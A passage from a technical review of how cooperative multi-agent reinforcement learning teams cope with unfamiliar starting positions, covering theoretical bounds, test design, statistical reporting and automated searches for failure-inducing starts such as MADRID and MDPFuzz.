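In their result, the trained policy's shortfall depends on how much better its actions could be in the states that the best policy visits from the test starts. Each state is weighted by the share of time the best policy spends there, with later steps discounted by γ. But training improves actions in the states that the trained policy visits from the training starts. The more these two sets of states differ, the less a good training result guarantees about performance from the test starts.

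The measure of this difference is the largest ratio between the two shares:

C = maxₛ d_best,test(s) / d_trained,train(s)

Suppose that the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state where the trained policy spent only 0.1% of its time. The ratio for that state is 100. Now let ε be the most that better actions could gain per decision, averaged over the states visited from the training starts. Kakade and Langford proved that

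shortfall from the test starts ≤ C · ε / (1 − γ)

A ratio of 100 therefore makes the guarantee 100 times weaker. The team could still do well, since its network might respond well in states it has rarely visited.

A second version of the bound uses the training start distribution as the denominator and has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, call this ratio the distribution mismatch coefficient. They proved a similar result for policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by following the slope of its expected return. When the slope under the training starts is nearly zero, training appears to have finished, but the policy is guaranteed to be nearly optimal from the test starts only if the coefficient isn't too large.

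The first version is more informative about new starting positions because it counts every state in an episode, including those the team only passes through.

The coefficient is asymmetric, unlike total variation distance. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that it is finite only if the distribution in the denominator covers every state that has nonzero probability in the numerator. Training across the whole map can therefore cover a test in the corners, but the reverse may not hold.

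Even a finite coefficient may not help in practice. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) proves that the coefficient is always finite in cooperative training, counting only states the agents can reach from the starting distribution. The proof relies on agents initially choosing among all their actions at random, which gives every reachable state some chance of occurring, but that chance can be tiny. Kakade and Langford describe a row of states where two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. In a row of length 50, an agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far end.

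Learning can also make rare states rarer. In another of their examples, an agent initially spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first state, it visits the second less often and so learns less about it. At its lowest, the second state's share of the agent's time is about 0.00001%. Similarly, a StarCraft team that has learned to win from the usual corners might rarely get into the messy situations that could have prepared it for other starts. Neither group that measured the losses tested this.

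Agarwal and colleagues show that a method called natural policy gradient avoids dependence on the coefficient under ideal conditions, where the policy has a separate entry for every state and the algorithm knows the exact gradient. The method then needs at most 2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the best return, whatever the starting distribution. However, when a simpler function replaces the separate entries, the coefficient multiplies the approximation error. The neural networks in MAPPO and QMIX are approximations of this kind, and they learn from a limited number of episodes.

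All of these guarantees assume a single agent that observes the full state. Kakade and Langford, like Agarwal and colleagues, assume a finite number of states. Kakade and Langford also require a simulator that can restart in states drawn from a chosen distribution, and a procedure that reliably finds nearly the best improvement to a policy.

The theory also uses the fact that, in such a problem, a single policy is best from every start. This may not be true for a team with limited sight. If the enemy could be in the north-west or the south-east corner and no unit can see it, the first observations are the same in both cases. The units have to search one corner first, and no policy can choose the right one every time, so some of the loss from a new start may be unavoidable.

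The coefficient for a StarCraft map is unknown because it depends on the best policy, which is also unknown. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) note that it is hard to measure how far conditions of this kind hold in practice. Even a known coefficient might give a very loose limit, because with γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and its square is 10,000.

The value identity and the bounds are mathematical results and don't need an experiment. Testing whether lack of practice caused a particular loss requires comparing the measured drops with the results of teams that trained on the test starts. The closest experiments add starting states to training in the cooking game Overcooked.

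### How one agent's error becomes the team's defeat

In the scouting task, all ten ground units have to attack the enemy. Suppose that each unit does its part correctly in 99% of episodes and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that all ten succeed is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

If a new start lowers each unit's success rate to 90%, the probability becomes

0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Each agent has become only nine points less reliable, but the team's success rate has fallen by 55.

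The result depends heavily on the assumption that units fail independently. If the ten units always made their mistakes in the same episodes, the team would still succeed 90% of the time. If no two units ever failed in the same episode, one of them would fail in every episode and the team would never succeed. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Sur and colleagues report how often individual units acted correctly, so the calculation offers only a possible explanation for the large losses.

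It also fits some maps better than others. On the kiting map, two Stalkers may be able to make up for a mistake by the third. But one unit's error can also change what its teammates see and do.

**Unfamiliar messages.** In TarMAC and NDQ, the sender's network learns to turn its observation into a list of numbers, and the receivers' networks learn which actions work well with those numbers. Neither method trains the messages to describe the state of the battle. When the scout starts somewhere new, its network may produce numbers that the receivers never got in training, or numbers that meant something else then. One agent's unfamiliar observation then affects every agent that receives its message.

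Yu and colleagues conclude that learned messages of this kind make policies brittle from OOD starts. Their results are consistent with this, since NDQ loses almost all its wins when the scout starts in the middle of the map. But the methods they compared differ in more than their messages. The attention team, which has no learned code, and plain QMIX also lose more than half of their wins from that start.

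They tested the messages more directly by switching them off during test episodes, but only in their own method, which also gives each agent the initial state. Its win rate fell by about 20% in Test 2 of the kiting map, and removing the messages did not improve it on the other tests. The messages in that method were therefore useful, or at least harmless, from new starts. The same experiment with NDQ or TarMAC would show whether their messages mislead the receivers. For now, the claim that learned messages cause failure is an inference from comparisons between whole methods.

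A new start may put teammates or enemies outside an agent's view. The agent must then act without knowing what the others are doing, so two units may go after the same target while no unit covers another target. Yu and colleagues tested part of this explanation by giving each QMIX agent the full state of the battle throughout the episode. On the scouting map with the scout in the middle, this team won 60% of episodes, compared with 28% for plain QMIX.

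Better information evidently helps, but the win rate of the team with the full state still fell 36 points from its 97% in training. Its agents knew where the enemy was, so the ground units, which do the fighting, didn't need the scout to find it, and the new start should hardly have made their task harder. The drop suggests a lack of practice, because the networks had always received scout and enemy positions that were close together and now received positions that were far apart.

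Many teams, including those Yu and colleagues trained, share one set of network weights among all their agents. This lets each agent learn from the others' experience, but agents with similar observations also tend to make the same mistake. If one ground unit heads for the wrong corner, others near it will probably do the same.

The calculation above shows that when a task needs all ten units, it is better for their mistakes to fall in the same episodes than in different ones. But in a task where teammates could cover for one another's mistakes, they can't do so if they all make them together. The StarCraft tests do not isolate the effect of shared weights.

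Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) compared shared and separate networks in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, but with new teammates instead of new starts. Agents that shared a network did much worse with their usual teammates but, to the researchers' surprise, coped better with unfamiliar ones. A likely reason is that identical agents can't each develop a favourite role.

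**Conventions that fit only familiar teammates.** The same experiment shows how strong such roles can become. Three agents trained together to cover three landmarks without colliding, using MADDPG, a method that gives each agent its own network. In the run that Matiisen and colleagues describe in detail, the team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes, and agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of those successes.

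The researchers then paired each trained agent with two simple partners that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. With agent 3, the group succeeded in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in 5% when it was landmark 1 and 2% when it was landmark 2. The agent could see where the others were but still didn't take the free landmark. Similar patterns appeared in all five training runs. When Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular teammate's habits, the success rate was about the same with trained and unfamiliar partners.

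In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) found that conventions can replace observation. In their game, four agents earn reward by predicting one another's actions. Agents with memory and observations scored 9.97. Agents with no input still scored about 9 by settling on regular action patterns that their teammates could learn. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed a fixed pattern, all versions scored between 4.0 and 4.8.

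These two experiments changed the teammates, not the starting positions. But a new start could also make a convention impossible to apply. For example, a team may have learned that the unit on the left attacks first. If the units start in a line from north to south, no unit is on the left, so they might all attack first, or none might. This is plausible, but no experiment described here has tested it by changing only the starting positions.

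The 2026 audit by Tessera and colleagues provides weak evidence in the same direction. They measured whether agents' simultaneous actions were linked in ways that the agents' current observations didn't explain, which can indicate a fixed convention. They found such links in four of the nine SMAX versions of the original SMAC maps and in none of the three SMACv2-style maps. Random starts may have made fixed conventions less useful, but the SMACv2-style maps also differ in other ways, and only three were tested.

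The prediction game shows more clearly what happens when the start of an episode varies. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. A prearranged pattern no longer worked. Agents with memory learned to infer from their observations where their partners were in the cycle, while agents without any input failed.

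## How should a test for new starting positions be built?

It is still unclear how much of each measured drop in performance comes from memorised play, lack of practice or a harder battle, partly because few tests can distinguish these causes. A good test has to show whether a team does worse from starts outside its training distribution, and whether this is because those starts are unfamiliar or because they are harder. Researchers have built such tests in three ways, which detect different failures.

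| Design | What a low score can reveal | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random generation, with one generator for training and testing | The team copes badly with varied starts, even after practising them | Failures from starts that the generator never produces |
| Held-out starts written by hand | The team fails from a particular new start | Failures from starts that nobody thought to write |
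| Held-out combinations of factors | The team fails when familiar settings occur together for the first time | Failures from a setting that is itself new |

### Random generation

SMACv2 creates a new battle at the start of every episode. With the default settings in the SMACv2 code, the generator works in three steps:

1. It draws the unit types. In the Terran battles, each unit has a 45% chance of being a Marine, 45% of being a Marauder and 10% of being a Medivac, which can only heal. If the teams are the same size, both get the same units.
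2. It picks one of two layouts, "surround" or "reflect", with equal probability.
3. It places the units on a map of 32 by 32. In a surround start, the friendly units stand in the centre and the enemies along the four diagonals. In a reflect start, the friendly units stand at random points on one side, and the enemy positions are their mirror image. A friendly unit 5 squares from its own edge therefore has an enemy counterpart 5 squares from the opposite edge.

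Ellis and colleagues use the same generator in training and testing, so the test battles are not OOD. For a finished team policy π, ρ_test = ρ_train means that

J(π; ρ_test) = J(π; ρ_train)

so any difference between the two measured win rates is sampling noise. A team that would lose from every other layout would still show no generalisation gap. The design does expose teams that replay a fixed sequence of actions, since they fail in training as well.

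*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub et al., 2022) recommends a related method from 2011, in which researchers tune an algorithm on one sample of environments and evaluate it on a second sample from the same set. This catches algorithms that work only on the maps used to tune them, but the second sample is again not OOD.

The StarCraft map with two bridges has the same limitation. A steadily rising win rate there is evidence only that the team can handle the range of starts in that variant of the map, although Panda and colleagues suggest reading it as evidence that an algorithm is learning a general strategy.

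SMACv2 could still provide an out-of-distribution test, because its starting positions are less varied than they seem. The friendly units never surround the enemy, and the two teams never scatter independently of each other. A researcher can add these layouts by writing a small piece of code that defines a new distribution.

An even simpler test, which needs no new layout, is to set the probability of one existing layout to zero in training, then test the team on that layout alone. Ellis and colleagues have already trained MAPPO on reflect starts alone, on surround starts alone and on both, in three battles with five units a side. All three versions had similar win rates, perhaps because agents can tell from their first positions which layout they are in. But Ellis and colleagues don't report how a team trained only on reflect starts does on surround starts. Since the two layouts seem about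 equally hard for teams that practise them, a large drop in win rate on that test would mostly be due to unfamiliarity.

### Starts written by hand

Yu et al. and Sur et al. wrote their test starting positions by hand. This lets researchers target a weakness they suspect, such as a team's lack of practice at looking for the enemy. But it finds only weaknesses that somebody suspected, which is one reason to search automatically for starting positions where the team performs badly.

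Hand-made tests often change the units as well as their positions. *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with five OOD tasks that change the starting positions, the combination of units, or both. The task that changes only the positions measures the effect of placement, and the tasks that change both test whether the two shifts together lower performance more than either alone.

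Another problem is that a new layout can be easier or harder than the old one for any team. *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has an example of each in a simulated warehouse, where robots carry shelves to goal tiles. One test layout has extra goal tiles, which helps the robots. The other moves the shelves towards the walls, where other shelves block the ones next to the wall. (The robots also continue learning in the new layouts, so this is a test of adaptation.) A team could score higher in the first layout than in the second even if it were equally prepared for both.

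### Is the new start winnable?

To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, researchers can train a second team on the test starts, using the same method and the same amount of training. Write J(A→B) for the win rate of a team that trained on starts A and plays from starts B. The drop then splits into two parts:

J(A→A) − J(A→B) = [J(A→A) − J(B→B)] + [J(B→B) − J(A→B)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two sets of starts. The second is the performance the team loses because the new starts are unfamiliar. It is also an estimate of the team's regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given situation than the best available policy would.

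Suppose, as an invented example, that a team wins 95% of episodes from its usual starts and 40% from new ones. If a second team that practised the new starts wins 90% from them, difficulty explains 5 points of the drop and unfamiliarity explains 50. If the second team wins only 45%, difficulty explains 50 points and unfamiliarity explains 5.

This control is inconclusive when the practised team loses, because the training method may have failed to find a way to win. On the two-bridge map, many teams ran out of time even on the variant they had trained on. But if even one team wins regularly from a start, that proves the start is winnable.

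The practised team may also have an unfair advantage. If every test episode of a search task puts the enemy in the north-west corner, a team that trains on those episodes can learn to walk there without looking, which a team without that practice couldn't know to do. A third team, trained on both sets of starts, makes a fairer comparison when the agents can't see at first which kind of episode they are in, because it has practised the test starts but still has to find the enemy.

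*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a check that takes less work, for a single agent that follows instructions in a grid of rooms. The researchers ran an already trained policy 100 times, recorded which rooms it entered, and then started the agent under test at ten random positions in each of those rooms. This excludes rooms that the trained policy never entered, but a reachable position isn't necessarily winnable, especially in a battle. The test is also probably easy, because every start is in a room that the earlier policy already visits.

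### Held-out combinations in SMAX

Kim and colleagues built the most systematic set of configurations so far. Their enemy scripts have five settings:

- whether the enemy shoots
- whether it attacks the closest, the weakest or a random unit
- whether its attacks are persistent
- whether it moves towards the centre, towards the friendly units or at random
- whether it selects the closest, the weakest or a random target

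An enemy that shoots can have 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 different scripts. For an enemy that doesn't shoot, the two attack settings have no effect, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9. The total is 63 scripts.

The starting distance between the team centres is

d = 32ρ + 2, with ρ = 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8

where 32 is the width of the map. (Here ρ is only a scale factor, not the initial-state distribution.) This gives the distances of 14.8, 21.2 and 27.6. With each unit up to 1 away from its nominal place, the gap between two opposing units, measured along the line between the centres, can differ from d by at most 2. The possible gaps are therefore 12.8 to 16.8, 19.2 to 23.2 and 25.6 to 29.6. A gap of 18, for example, never occurs.

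From the 189 combinations of script and distance, Kim and colleagues chose three pairs of training and test sets. Counting the configurations at each distance gives this table:

| Set | Distance 14.8 | Distance 21.2 | Distance 27.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, training | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Small, test | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium, training | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Medium, test | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Large, training | 8 | 11 | 11 |
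| Large, test | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Each training set contains every distance in its test set, so the test sets can show how agents handle new opponents but not what happens when a familiar opponent starts at a new distance.

Some of the test opponents are also close to training opponents. Kim and colleagues require only that the training and test sets share no configuration, so a test configuration can differ from a training one in just one setting, as two of the three scripts in the small test set do.

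Three scripts in the large test set occur at two distances each, two of them at 14.8 and 21.2 and the third at 14.8 and 27.6. Comparing win rates against the same script at its two distances would show how much distance matters. Kim and colleagues don't report win rates by distance, though. Their appendix adds results for each battle, but these are still averaged over all the distances.

A breakdown by configuration might have been too noisy in any case. At each evaluation, Kim and colleagues run 256 copies of the game for 256 steps, drawing configurations from the training and test sets combined. An episode of the longest battle can take 250 steps, so only one complete episode per copy is guaranteed, or about six for each of the 40 configurations in the large set. With six episodes and a 50% win rate, the standard error is about 20 percentage points. Pooling all eight training runs would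 reduce the error to about 7 points.

Evaluating for a fixed number of steps can also bias the result toward short episodes. A copy of the game that finishes quickly starts another episode, while a longer episode may still be running when the evaluation stops. This is a particular concern when testing new starting positions, because starting distance affects how long an episode lasts. Running a fixed number of episodes per configuration avoids the problem.

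The same simulator could test distance properly with different sets. Every version would use the same enemy scripts in training and testing:

- **A new distance between familiar ones.** Train at 14.8 and 27.6, and test at 21.2.
- **A new distance beyond the familiar ones.** Train at 14.8 and 21.2, and test at 27.6.
- **A new pairing.** Train with script A at 14.8 and script B at 27.6, then swap the distances.

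The published training sets don't have enough overlap for a clean version of this test. In the large set, 28 of the 29 scripts occur at only one distance.

Two other benchmarks keep most factors constant. *Coordination Matters* (2026) has nine configurations that vary the size of the area, the number of tasks or the number of agents independently. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, keeps the number of friendly units, the terrain zones and the make-up of the enemy team constant in its held-out battles. A placement test likewise needs to vary only the starting positions.

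### Episodes and training runs

The standard error of about 0.35 percentage points from Yu and colleagues' 20,000 test episodes applies to a single trained team and does not include variation between training runs.

Suppose that researchers train K teams and test each for N episodes. Let p be the average win rate and τ the standard deviation of the teams' true win rates. The standard error of the average is then approximately

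√( τ²/K + p(1 − p)/(K·N) )

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term, so researchers have to train more teams to shrink the first. The table shows the effect for an average win rate of 50% and a τ of 15 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure. The intervals use Student's t distribution because the spread is estimated from only a few runs.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% interval |
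|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 15.0 | impossible to estimate |
| 3 | 320 | 8.8 | ±38 |
| 5 | 320 | 6.8 | ±19 |
| 10 | 320 | 4.8 | ±11 |
| 20 | 320 | 3.4 | ±7 |

Testing ten teams for 320 episodes each gives a much better estimate than testing one team for 20,000. It uses less than a fifth as many test episodes but requires ten times as much training.

Measured results are similar. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety limits, trained every method 20 times in each of eight environments. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and further runs narrowed it only slightly. In two environments, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three happened to agree. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a method is consistent.

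Detecting rare collapses takes even more training runs. If one run in ten produces a team that fails from a new start, three runs will include no such team 73% of the time (0.9³). Ten runs will include none 35% of the time, so collapses could still be fairly common even if ten runs show none. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They recommend ten training runs, with 32 test episodes at regular intervals during training and 320 for the best policy found. For a single team, the standard error can be up to 8.8 percentage points with 32 episodes and up to 2.8 with 320. Among newer papers, Panda and colleagues use three training runs, *Coordination Matters* uses five, and Kim and colleagues use eight for each battle.

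Kim and colleagues' statistics suit this kind of data. They treat each training run as one observation, however many episodes it includes. They compute confidence intervals by resampling battles and then training runs within each battle, so the intervals reflect variation among both battles and runs.

Researchers also have to decide whether to test every team from the same list of starts. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (2026) uses the same 200 starting conditions for all methods and training runs, so no method gets an easier set by luck. The researchers note that their conclusions therefore apply only to that evaluation design, not to every task a team might meet. With fixed starts and no random choices by the agents, the standard error between runs can be zero, though individual episodes still differ in outcome. A second, freshly drawn list would show whether the results hold for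 other starts from the same test distribution.

Error bars are hard to interpret unless researchers say which sources of variation they cover. The reporting checklist reproduced in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a question about this, but the answer, "We have reported test results", doesn't name any.

### Averages that hide failures

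Failures matter most in a test of new starting positions, but ordinary summaries tend to obscure them. An average can hide a start from which the team always loses, especially if the average also includes the training starts, as Sur and colleagues' overall ranking does.

A test should therefore report the score from the worst starting position as well as the average, but the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If a team's true win rate is 80% from each of ten starting positions and it plays 32 episodes from each, its lowest measured win rate will typically be about 69%. Scoring the worst position again on new episodes corrects this.

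Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This keeps a few odd runs from skewing a comparison of algorithms, but in a test of new starting positions, those runs may be the failures the test is meant to find. If eight of ten teams win 90% of their games from a new start and the other two win none, the mean is 72% and the interquartile mean is 90%. Gorsane and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each score and would show the two failures.

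The choice of tests can change a conclusion too. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, which had five training runs per method. Over all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' values. On only six of the maps, two each of easy, medium and hard, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. A researcher who writes ten test starts and reports only six could change the conclusion in the same way without intending to.

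Fixing the test starts in advance prevents this, as long as nobody has used them to develop the method. *GARDEN* (2026), which describes a system that designs reward functions for teams, sets a good example by disclosing that the researchers had looked at one of the held-out SMAX scenarios during pilot experiments, so the evaluation was not fully blind.

### A protocol

The following steps combine these controls. They require three sets of teams. If each set has ten teams, that means 30 training runs for each method and battle. This is a lot of training, but Kim and colleagues trained each method 120 times across five battles and three sizes of configuration set.

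1. Write down the training and test distributions, with the possible positions of every unit and their probabilities. State which test starts lie outside the training support.
2. Change only the positions. Keep the map, units, enemy script, reward and time limit the same.
3. Include a start close to training, a start far from it and a new combination of familiar positions. Fix the list before training the final teams, and disclose any start that was part of a pilot.
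4. Train one set of teams on the usual starts, one on the test starts and one on both, with the same method and amount of training. Aim for ten runs in each set. With three or fewer, present the results as individual cases.
5. Choose each run's final policy by its results on the training starts only. Then stop all learning and exploration.
6. Play at least 320 episodes per team from each configuration, using the same list of starts for every team. A thousand episodes reduce the standard error to at most 1.6 points.
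7. Report the win rate of every run from every configuration, with training starts in a separate column. Give the average over the test starts, the worst start after a replay, and the number of runs that collapsed.
8. Subtract the win rates to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, and calculate the confidence intervals across training runs.

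## How can the most damaging starting positions be found?

Researchers who choose starting positions by hand can test only a few of them. In an 11-a-side football simulation, the 20 outfield players and the ball have 42 position coordinates in total. Even if each coordinate could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴² starting configurations, so three or four hand-picked tests can easily miss the configurations from which a team plays badly.

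Random starts reveal common failures but not rare ones. If a policy fails in a share p of episodes, it takes about 3/p episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That means 300 episodes for a policy that fails once in a hundred, and 300,000 for one that fails once in a hundred thousand. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, encountered this problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a reliable random test would have taken more episodes than the training did.

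A search for damaging starting positions varies the initial configuration θ to maximise some measure of failure F(θ, π). The finished policy π stays fixed, whereas training changes the policy and keeps the starting rule fixed. Each trial runs the policy from one start, and how badly it does guides the choice of the next start.

### Earlier searches

Agents fail much more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those early failures to predict the likelihood of failure from the initial conditions alone. They then drew many starts at random and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent failed. For the typical humanoid, the expected number of episodes before a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its weaker versions. It also draws every start from the usual distribution,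 so it finds rare failures from familiar starts but doesn't find OOD starts.

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) searches for initial states from which an agent fails. It adapts fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many slightly altered inputs until it crashes. MDPFuzz picks an initial state from a pool, changes it slightly and plays an episode. If the agent fails, it records the new state. Otherwise, it adds the new state to the pool if the reward was lower than before the change or the episode passed through unusual states. It picks an initial state more often if small changes to it greatly affect the reward.

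One of the five tests of MDPFuzz used a team of three agents that had to reach landmarks without colliding. In 12 hours, MDPFuzz tried about 531,000 altered starting positions and found about 81 that led to collisions.

That number is unreliable because Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found two severe bugs in the code for this task. The pool stored a reference to each initial state instead of a copy, and the state changed as the episode ran, so the program was altering the final states of earlier episodes. The program also didn't use the altered initial states when it measured how sensitive the agents were to small changes.

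Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote the method and tested it on seven tasks. A simpler version, which ignores unusual states and keeps only starts that lower the reward, found at least as many failures on every task. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. Altering starts and keeping the damaging ones therefore works, but measuring novelty does not seem to help.

### How MADRID searches a football pitch

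MADRID is the most detailed search for bad starting positions in a team game. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* and tested it on TiZero, a team trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side matches in the Google Research Football simulator. TiZero controls the ten outfield players, and the game's own AI controls the goalkeeper.

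A configuration θ in MADRID is the list of 42 coordinates. To judge how damaging it is, MADRID estimates TiZero's regret from that start:

Regret(θ) = V^θ(π\*, π_T) − V^θ(π_T, π_T)

Here π_T is TiZero and π\* is the best policy against it. V^θ(A, B) is team A's average score against team B from starting position θ, where a goal for A counts as 1, a goal for B as −1 and no goal as 0. The episode ends at the first goal.

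TiZero is the opponent in both terms of the regret. A search only for starts where TiZero concedes would mostly find hopeless ones, such as an opponent alone with the ball in front of the goal. Regret excludes these starts because the best policy concedes from them too, which gives a regret of −1 − (−1) = 0.

Nobody knows the best policy, so MADRID uses 51 reference policies in its place. Of these, 48 are earlier versions of TiZero, saved during training, and three are the game's built-in bots. By definition, no reference policy π_R can do better against TiZero than π\* does:

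V^θ(π\*, π_T) ≥ V^θ(π_R, π_T)

Subtracting TiZero's own result from both sides gives

Regret(θ) ≥ V^θ(π_R, π_T) − V^θ(π_T, π_T)

The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the true regret. If an early version of TiZero gets a result 0.5 better than the finished one from some starting position, the best policy would do at least 0.5 better too. Even a generally weak reference policy is useful if it handles that position well. A low bound doesn't show that TiZero plays well, because the reference policies may share its weakness.

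MADRID sorts configurations by where the ball is. It divides the pitch into 160 cells and keeps a separate set of cells for each of 51 reference policies, so its archive has 160 × 51 = 8,160 places. Each place holds the configuration with the highest estimated regret found so far. Without these divisions, the search might produce thousands of versions of the same failure.

After filling some places with random configurations, MADRID repeats four steps:

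1. Pick a stored configuration and its reference policy.
2. Add random noise from a Gaussian distribution to the coordinates of the players and the ball.
3. Play from the new configuration, with the reference policy against TiZero and with TiZero against itself. Average the difference over four repetitions.
4. Find the cell that contains the new ball position. Store the new configuration there if the place is empty or the new regret is higher.

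In their experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues used a variant called CMA-ME, which also adapts the noise to favour the kinds of change that have worked so far. A run of 5,000 iterations took about 8.5 days.

### One update, with invented numbers

Suppose MADRID picks a configuration stored for the medium bot, with the ball at (0.55, 0.10). MADRID then adds noise, which moves the ball to (0.63, 0.04) and shifts every player a little. The ball is now in a neighbouring cell, where the configuration stored for the medium bot has an estimated regret of 0.50.

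From the new start, the bot scores against TiZero in three episodes and the fourth ends without a goal, so its average result is 3/4 = 0.75. When TiZero takes the bot's place, it scores once, concedes once and twice gets no goal, which averages 0. The estimated regret is

0.75 − 0 = 0.75

This is higher than 0.50, so the new configuration replaces the old one. If the bot had scored only once and never conceded, the estimate would have been 0.25 and MADRID would have thrown the new configuration away.

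### What the search found in TiZero

Each test episode lasted at most 128 steps, while a full match lasts 3,000. Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches that drew every new configuration at random instead of altering a stored one. One kept the same archive as MADRID, and the other kept none.

With random configurations and no archive, the average regret was slightly below zero, meaning TiZero generally did better than the reference policies. Random search with an archive kept up with MADRID at first, then fell behind because it couldn't build on the bad starts it had already found. By the end, MADRID had the highest average regret, and a weaker reference policy did better than TiZero from about 90% of the configurations MADRID had stored.

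The reference policies also scored against TiZero in about 70% of episodes from MADRID's starts, and most of the rest ended without a goal. The scoring rate is weaker evidence than the regret, because some of those starts may favour the attackers. The later versions of TiZero exposed the largest regrets. Bad starts occurred all over the pitch, but the regret tended to be higher when the ball was near the goal the reference policy was attacking.

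Samvelyan and colleagues watched the episodes with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of failure. Near the opponent's goal, TiZero can shoot from a narrow angle, wait so long to shoot that the goalkeeper takes the ball, or fail to pass to a teammate with a better chance. It also passes to players who are clearly offside, which gives the opponent a free kick, and sometimes shoots into its own goal. The reference policies often scored from the same starts.

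Some of the failures look like fixed habits. TiZero's players always sprint, which makes their shots less accurate. Its defenders try to block opponents instead of tackling them, so a slow-moving attacker can walk past three defenders and score.

These results show that a team with an excellent match record can play badly from many positions, but not how much of this is due to unfamiliar starts. TiZero trained on a hand-made series of increasingly difficult settings, and Samvelyan and colleagues don't compare the starts they found with the ones TiZero had practised. A pass to an offside player, for example, could just as well happen during an ordinary match.

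The search also tested only one trained team. The three runs repeated the search but not TiZero's training, so a separately trained TiZero might handle the same starts well. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) lists MADRID among the methods that optimise only one side of a contest. If TiZero learned to handle the stored starts, researchers would need to search again to find its new weaknesses.

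### Newer searches

Playing full episodes is the slowest part of a search. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid some of these episodes with DisQ, a method that selects which starts to play. It applies to teams in which each agent estimates how much reward the team can still earn. Since the agents share one reward, their estimates should roughly agree. If one agent estimates 100 and another estimates 20 from the same start, at least one of them is wrong, and they may not coordinate well. DisQ plays a start only if the gap between the estimates is above a set threshold.

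In most of the settings Gross and colleagues tested, across four cooperative tasks, DisQ revealed more failures than random testing or a genetic search, which combines and alters the worst starts found so far. They count an episode as a failure if its reward is unusually low compared with ordinary test episodes. Unlike regret, this measure doesn't show whether the agents played badly or the start was hard. DisQ also misses disagreements that appear only later in the episode.

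Finding starting positions where agents' value estimates disagree probably wouldn't work directly on the teams in the StarCraft tests. MAPPO's critic gives one estimate for the whole team, so there are no separate estimates to compare. QMIX has a score for each agent, but training only requires the mixed total to match the team's reward, so a difference between two agents' scores doesn't necessarily mean they predict different outcomes.

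The failures a search finds depend on what it maximises. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for episodes in which the agents' individual rewards are very uneven, for example because two predators chase the prey while a third lags behind. A search for defeats could miss these episodes, since a team can win with one member doing nothing. When each method was given 18,000 episodes, *FairTest* found on average about three times as many uneven ones as the best alternative.

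Simple random testing is still worth including. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave random testing and five search methods 12 hours each on three single-agent tasks in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A corrected version of MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three, but random testing came second on the two simpler ones because it could run so many episodes. On a walking task, MDPFuzz found 11,945 failures and random testing found 8,026. In a driving simulator with a much larger space of starts, random testing fell to fourth, with 157 failures to MDPFuzz's 291. The methods rarely found failures from the same starting conditions, so one method may find a start that another misses.

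None of these searches covers the StarCraft maps where Yu and colleagues and Sur and colleagues measured their losses, so their hand-written tests may miss the most damaging starts.

### Could the start ever happen?

A common objection is that these searches find positions that would never occur. MADRID draws its initial coordinates uniformly from almost the whole pitch, and Samvelyan and colleagues describe no check that a configuration could arise in a match. MADRID would accept a start with eight defenders in one corner if its regret was high enough.

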